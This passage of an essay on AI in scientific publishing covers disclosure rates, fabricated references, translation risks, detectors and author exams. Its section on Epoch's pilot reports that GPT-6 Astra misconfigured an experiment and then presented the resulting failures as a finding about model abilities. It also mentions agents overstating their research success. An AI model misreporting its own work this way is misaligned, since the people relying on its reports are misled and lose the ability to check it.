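He and Bu suggest that policies may be moving some authors towards disclosure, because the rate is rising. Their figures offer little support for this. About 70 per cent of the journals had an AI policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in those journals. That is roughly the share one would expect if policies had no effect and the journals were of similar size.

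### Why mathematicians disclose so much more

Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August. In August, 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship.

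De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened all 152 preprints that appeared in two branches of mathematics between 14 and 18 September and read what they said about AI. The sample is small, but reading the statements gave him more detail than a keyword search would:

| AI statement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 56% |
| No AI used | 6 | 4% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5% |
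| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 35% |

De Bie then wrote to every paper's authors. He asked those without a statement to add one and thanked the rest, sometimes suggesting improvements. When he published the results, he had received 33 replies, some of them generated by AI. Several authors promised to add a statement, while others refused on principle to name the model they had used.

The contrast with He and Bu is partly due to timing. Their count ends in early 2025 and the mathematicians' begins in April 2026, so disclosure in chemistry may also have risen since then. The mathematicians were also posting preprints, so no journal could move their disclosures into a cover letter that readers never see.

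The larger difference is in what people disclose. Of the 61 mathematicians' papers that reported using AI, 53 reported using it for the mathematics. If a model found the key step in a proof, an author who doesn't say so is claiming credit for it, and most mathematicians would regard that as dishonest. They would not feel the same way about undisclosed help with punctuation. Only 5 per cent of the papers disclosed just the kind of help that VALENCE mainly permits, and even De Bie, who favours openness, says that disclosing language editing alone is often not obligatory. The 5 per cent is therefore a better guide to what chemists might do than the headline figure of about half.

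Mathematicians may also risk less by disclosing AI help. A referee can check a proof but not a reported chemical yield, so a chemist's disclosure may arouse more suspicion. AI's successes in mathematics have also made it respectable there, and well-regarded mathematicians acknowledge its help.

Norms changed in the same months. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June, calls for full disclosure of AI tools. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, reported that the preprint site arXiv would ban authors for a year if there was incontrovertible evidence that they hadn't checked a model's output. That penalty is for not checking output, rather than for not disclosing AI use, though it reminds authors that their papers are being scrutinised. The models were also improving quickly, so the figures can't show how much of the rise from 4 to 25 per cent came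 from new norms and how much from mathematicians having more to disclose.

### What a voluntary rule can achieve

Under VALENCE, authors should disclose substantial AI use, but there is no penalty if they don't. In *Rethinking Publication*, Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) argue that such rules fail because authors who disclose risk stigma and uncertain liability and get nothing in return. They cite He and Bu's figure of one in a thousand as proof. That conclusion looks too strong given the figures from mathematics, where authors began disclosing in large numbers without journals compelling them to. But Lu and colleagues are right about the incentives for a chemist who has used a chatbot to translate and gains no credit by saying so.

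Their alternative is for referees to grade a paper by whether the best available AI system could have produced it, whatever the authors say they did. This wouldn't depend on the authors' honesty, but referees would have to know what those systems can do, which changes every few months.

When few articles disclose AI use, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing statement. Suppose that 60 of every 100 chemistry articles involve substantial AI use and that five of those 60 disclose it. Of the 95 articles without a statement, 55 still involve it, or 58 per cent, which is close to the 60 per cent for all articles. If 30 of the 60 disclosed it, the share among articles without a statement would fall to 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent, and a reader who assumed that those articles were written without AI would still be wrong almost half the time.

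Requiring every author to make a statement about AI use would do far more. In De Bie's sample, only six papers included a statement that no AI had been used. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. Authors could still lie, but many who would willingly leave out a statement would hesitate to sign a false one.

Some researchers want longer statements. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals to require detailed disclosure, and sets an example by listing everything he used a model for in his essay, including finding words he could remember only by their definitions. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. Both would tell readers more than VALENCE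 does, but when disclosure is voluntary, each extra demand gives authors another reason to disclose nothing. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) points out that publishers tend to treat disclosure as simple reporting, although statements are hard to write and authors worry about how they will look. Ananikov's ready-made sentence is therefore a better starting point for chemists who use AI only to translate and edit.

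The editors among the 24 chemists could find out fairly cheaply whether their rule works. Word counts wouldn't help them much. For a journal with 100 articles a year, using the percentages in the earlier example, chance alone would give the estimate of AI use a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. But anyone can count disclosure statements. An editor could do it for the year before a journal adopts VALENCE and the year after, ideally alongside a similar journal that doesn't adopt it, because disclosure may be rising everywhere. De Bie read 152 papers and wrote to their authors by hand, and for most chemistry journals the job would be smaller.

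## What experiments and known failures show

An honest disclosure statement doesn't make an article accurate, so the chemists rely on the author to verify facts and references, edit the output thoroughly and draw the conclusions. Recent experiments suggest that the best models now produce far fewer fake references than chatbots did in 2023, but that authors still have good reasons to draw their own conclusions.

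### How often models invent references

Even when a paper was not in its training text, a model can produce a reference that looks right. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for computer science references and checked the 331,809 they could extract. Famous papers kept appearing in repeated runs, while the invented ones tended to change. The models invented 28 per cent of the references dated 2000 and 99 per cent of those dated 2025. A paper from 2000 has had a quarter of a century to appear in other people's reference lists, but a model can't have learned about a paper that came out after its training. This is a problem for people writing review articles, who mostly want recent work.

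Overall, the rate ranged from 14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 51 per cent for GPT-5 and 95 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan. Turning on web search made no consistent difference. But Xu and colleagues required 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, so a model that could produce only six good ones had to give fewer than requested or make up the rest. Xu and colleagues treat their figures as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens when people write articles.

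Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten mostly small models without web search in four fields, including structural engineering and biomedicine. They produced 69,557 references, and the share that were made up ranged from 11 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor. The true rates are probably a little lower, because a check of 75 references counted as made up found that 8 were real. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work. None gave a formal reference unless asked for one, so authors run most of this risk when they use a chatbot to find literature.

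Web search helps but doesn't remove the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the web addresses that ten systems with search cited when answering research questions. If an address didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented between 3 and 13 per cent of their addresses. Agents that search in many steps and write long reports invented a larger share on average than models with a simple search, mainly because one Google agent invented 13 per cent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 per cent.

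Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program for checking links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, and from about 5 or 6 to below 1 per cent for the other two. The program gave no clear result for 10 to 20 per cent of the addresses, partly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. In the main test, most of the blocked pages were on academic publishers' sites, including ScienceDirect, which chemists' references are likely to link to.

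Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was a 2023 test in which 55 per cent of ChatGPT's references were fake. In the repeat, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, although some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the old finding as expired, a label they use once an effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size. A fifth of 55 per cent is 11 per cent, so the label alone does not show that the problem has disappeared. But Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results for the leading models as zero or close to it.

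| Test | Systems | Share invented |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 test, cited by Queen and Zou | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 55% of references |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models, mostly from 2025 | 14–95% of references |
| Naser | 10 mostly small models without search | 11–57% of references |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 systems with search | 3–13% of web addresses |
| Queen and Zou | GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rarely any references |

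The rows measure different things, so the fall in the table exaggerates how much any one model has improved, but it is still a good reason to use a recent model. An author who uses DeepSeek, as in Ananikov's sample statement, should check how the current version performs, because the 2025 version invented 14 per cent of references in one of these tests and 29 per cent in another.

Even a very good model doesn't make checking unnecessary in a long review. If it invents one reference in 1,000, the probability that a list of 300 contains at least one invention is

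1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The author also can't tell which one it is without looking. Asking another model to check was unreliable in 2025. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references and let them search the web. The average model classified only 38 per cent correctly, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

### How many invented references get published

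Authors were citing non-existent works long before chatbots. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) discusses one such work that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, and warns against assuming that a chatbot made it up. People copy references from each other without opening the cited works, so a mistake can spread for years. A single non-existent reference in a paper is therefore poor evidence that the paper's author used AI.

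Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, got round this by looking at 111 million references together. Some references matched no known work even before chatbots, mainly because of ordinary mistakes, so they used that earlier share as a baseline and attributed the later increase to AI. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27 percentage points in a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 0.39 points in preprints on arXiv. By extending the trend to December, they estimated that the four collections they studied had nearly 147,000 invented references for 2025. Their data are observational, but subfields and papers with more signs of AI writing also had more of these references, which makes AI the most likely cause.

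A second count is far lower. Tay says that Topaz and colleagues reported in The Lancet that they had checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about 0.004 per cent. They counted specific references they could identify as fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from an increase, which will also include fabrications that nobody could prove individually. The lower figure is safer as a minimum. At the higher rate, 100 reviews of 300 references each would contain about 80 fabricated references.

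Zhao and colleagues found many papers with one or two invented references and few with dozens, which suggests that otherwise ordinary authors accept some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. Journals catch few invented references. Of those found in preprints on bioRxiv, a biology site, 85 per cent were still in the published article.

Checking habits help to explain this. In Xu and colleagues' survey of computer scientists, 58 of 75 AI users said they always verify a perfect-looking reference from a chatbot. But only 48 of 84 authors said they always check that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it, and only 7 of 30 reviewers said they examine reference lists carefully. People tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so the real figures are probably lower. The chemists are right to make authors responsible for checking references, since referees mostly don't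 check them.

### What can go wrong in translation and editing

Invented references are easy to count because each one can be checked by finding out whether it exists. It is harder to count mistranslations in a chemistry article, since the checker has to know both languages and the chemistry, and decide whether each change matters.

Russian has no articles, so translators into English have to add information that isn't in the original. "Примеси снижают выход" can mean "Impurities reduce the yield", which is a general claim, or "The impurities reduce the yield", which is about this sample. Both are good English. A chatbot will choose one from the context, and only the author knows whether it chose correctly.

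Editing can also make a modest result sound more impressive. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots may have edited out sentences such as "the additive made no difference", but the timing alone doesn't establish this, because authors may also have chosen different topics or stopped submitting disappointing results. A chemist can still check that every negative result in the draft is also in the edited version.

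Two co-authors can estimate how many errors remain in a translation if they check it separately against the Russian. Suppose that one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second reader has found 8 of the first reader's 12, or two thirds. If that is also the second reader's success rate for errors in general, the total is about

10 ÷ (8/12) = 15.

Together they found 14 different errors, so roughly one remains. That estimate is probably too low, because both readers are likely to miss the same errors when the text is fluent. If the two lists barely overlap, the translation needs another careful reading. A co-author who reads only the English can't take part in this check, however good their English is.

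### Whether models recognise an important result

Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by hand as if employees had submitted them. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six models met the group's standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and relied too much on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

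In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment from the previous round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is like a chemist reporting that a catalyst doesn't work after forgetting to turn on the heater. One such error shows only that a leading model can make this kind of mistake. The average scores are better evidence of a general weakness, though they come from one organisation whose work isn't chemistry.

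Models also prefer their own output on tasks other than Epoch's. Queen and Zou retested 50 findings and only three had become stronger, one of which was that models acting as judges favour their own answers. A chatbot is therefore a biased judge of whether the conclusion it wrote is better than the author's original.

Evans had 6,749 scientists, including chemists, rate ideas that AI models had developed from the scientists' own preprints. No model proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect, unless asked to. Automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the experts. But the scientists were biased too, favouring ideas that resembled their own. A human author may cling to a favourite mechanism for the same reason, so leaving the conclusions to people doesn't guarantee that they will be good.

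Other tests had similar results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported on a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories did rigorous research but still needed human guidance. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement. Owen and Bye conclude in their subtitle that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim otherwise.

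These are good reasons to follow the chemists' rule on conclusions today, but they may not last. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in a single attempt, and 44 per cent of the findings that Queen and Zou retested no longer held. If models learn to judge results as well as a good chemist does, the rule will have to rest on Ananikov's argument about responsibility.

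### The Elsevier articles and the Herzen proposal

In March 2024, two Elsevier journals became well known for articles that nobody seemed to have read before publication. Chalhoub (2025) recounts both cases in *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*. An article in Radiology Case Reports contained an apology from "an AI language model" for having no access to patient data. That article has since been removed. The introduction to an article in Surfaces and Interfaces, a materials science journal, began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", and the journal later retracted the article.

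VALENCE would have prevented both embarrassments, since even a quick edit would have removed the phrases. It is less clear what the retraction shows about undisclosed AI use, because the journal cited duplicated text and images as well as suspected undisclosed AI use, which broke its policy. The article might well have been retracted for the duplicated images even if its introduction had been flawless.

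The two cases show that authors, referees and editors can all miss an obvious leftover chatbot sentence, but not how often this happens. An author who deletes the chatbot's greeting but leaves its invented references attracts no attention, although the references harm readers more than a silly opening line does.

In March 2026, librarians at Herzen University, a teacher-training university in St Petersburg, presented a service against what they call "new plagiarism", meaning unreliable text and references that enter publications through careless use of generative AI. In April, according to www1.ru's *A "Black List" of Scientific Fakes May Appear in Russia*, they proposed a shared database of publications that journals have retracted because of generated references, so that other authors don't cite them. Svetlana Morozova, the library's deputy director, said that such chains of citations were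 already common abroad. Representatives of the Academy attended the conference where the librarians made the proposal.

The report of the proposal gives no count of Russian cases, so it shows that people who handle publications every day are concerned, but not how common the problem is in Russia. The database would also start small. If most invented references pass review and nobody notices them afterwards, few of the articles containing them will be retracted. Software that checks references at submission would prevent more harm, and Morozova also suggested developing better software for finding invented references. Of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 70 per cent firmly supported automated checks at submission.

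### What an AI-text detector can and can't do

Chalhoub suggests backing the rules with random audits or AI-detection checks, with people overseeing any detector. Such a detector estimates whether a model wrote a text. To judge whether it would help enforce VALENCE, an editor needs to know how often it is wrong and what it is used to find.

Suppose that a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts and that AI helped substantially with 600 of them. A hypothetical detector flags 90 per cent of these, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 400:

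- Correct flags: 0.90 × 600 = 540.
- False flags: 0.05 × 400 = 20.

If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of 400 manuscripts written without AI, 20 authors have to defend work they wrote themselves. If second-language authors wrote 300 of those manuscripts and the detector wrongly flagged 20 per cent of theirs, the number would rise to 0.20 × 300 + 0.05 × 100 = 65. An average error rate can hide this difference, so an editor needs the rate for the kind of authors who submit to the journal.

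The bigger problem for the chemists is that their rules allow AI translation. Suppose that 30 of the 600 AI-assisted manuscripts contain text that nobody checked, and that the detector flags 27 of them. The other 533 of its 560 flags, or 95 per cent, would then fall on authors who had not committed this offence. The share would also be 95 per cent with a perfect detector, which would flag all 600 manuscripts, including 570 whose authors had checked the text.

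Running the detector on a Russian author's original text would avoid flagging a permitted AI translation. But an error rate measured on English essays may not apply to chemistry articles in Russian. An editor could measure the rate by running the detector on articles that the journal published before ChatGPT existed, because almost every flag would then be false. If it flagged 20 out of 400 old articles, the error rate would be about 5 per cent, give or take two percentage points. The true rate for new articles could be higher if the developers had trained the detector on those old ones.

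### Testing whether authors understand their paper

An editor who worries about unchecked work can question the author instead of examining the text. Mirończuk suggested live questioning before anyone had tested it for this purpose. In September 2026, *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues) reported an early trial of a supervised exam that a model writes for each author about their own manuscript.

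They recruited 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly doctoral students in computing and cognitive science. Each took one exam on their own paper and another on an unfamiliar paper emailed to them the day before. Each exam had eight questions and a 15-minute limit. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions, such as why a method was appropriate when the paper didn't explain it, or under what conditions the main finding would fail. On such an exam, Orlova might have to explain why finding no palladium in the filtered solution doesn't prove that none dissolved during the reaction. An author who had accepted the chatbot's version of her closing paragraph might struggle to explain this.

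Participants scored an average of 49.7 out of 100 on exams about their own papers and 27.2 on exams about unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen exam on a participant's own paper would have a higher score than a randomly chosen exam on an unfamiliar paper about 90 per cent of the time. Scores on unfamiliar papers did not differ significantly between those from the participant's field and those from other fields, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference. The multiple-choice questions were nearly useless because people could search the paper for the answers.

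This is good evidence that the exam can distinguish authors from strangers who had little time or reason to prepare. It is weaker evidence that the exam would catch someone who has AI write a paper and then spends a week studying it, which is the case a journal would care about. Two participants' results don't settle how well such a person would do. One had a chatbot explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored only 1.3, while another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, almost as much as on their own paper.

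The exam also failed too many real authors. Payan and colleagues estimate that its false-positive rate would be around 20 per cent at best. Suppose 1,000 authors take the exam, 50 of them don't understand their papers, and it fails 45 of those 50. It would also fail 0.20 × 950 = 190 authors who do understand their papers, so about 81 per cent of the 235 who failed would have understood their papers.

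Much of the blame lies with the grading. Participants complained that they didn't know how much detail to give and that the grader rejected reasonable answers. One protested at losing marks on his explanation of something he had invented himself. Some got questions about a co-author's part, which would be a serious problem in chemistry, where co-authors often divide the work. More time and better grading should reduce these errors, but the exam would still test only understanding, so a chemist who knows the subject well could pass it even after making up the data.

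Payan and colleagues advise against treating a poor result as proof of a violation. An editor would do best to use it to decide which authors to talk to, and could sensibly start the conversation with the unanswered questions.
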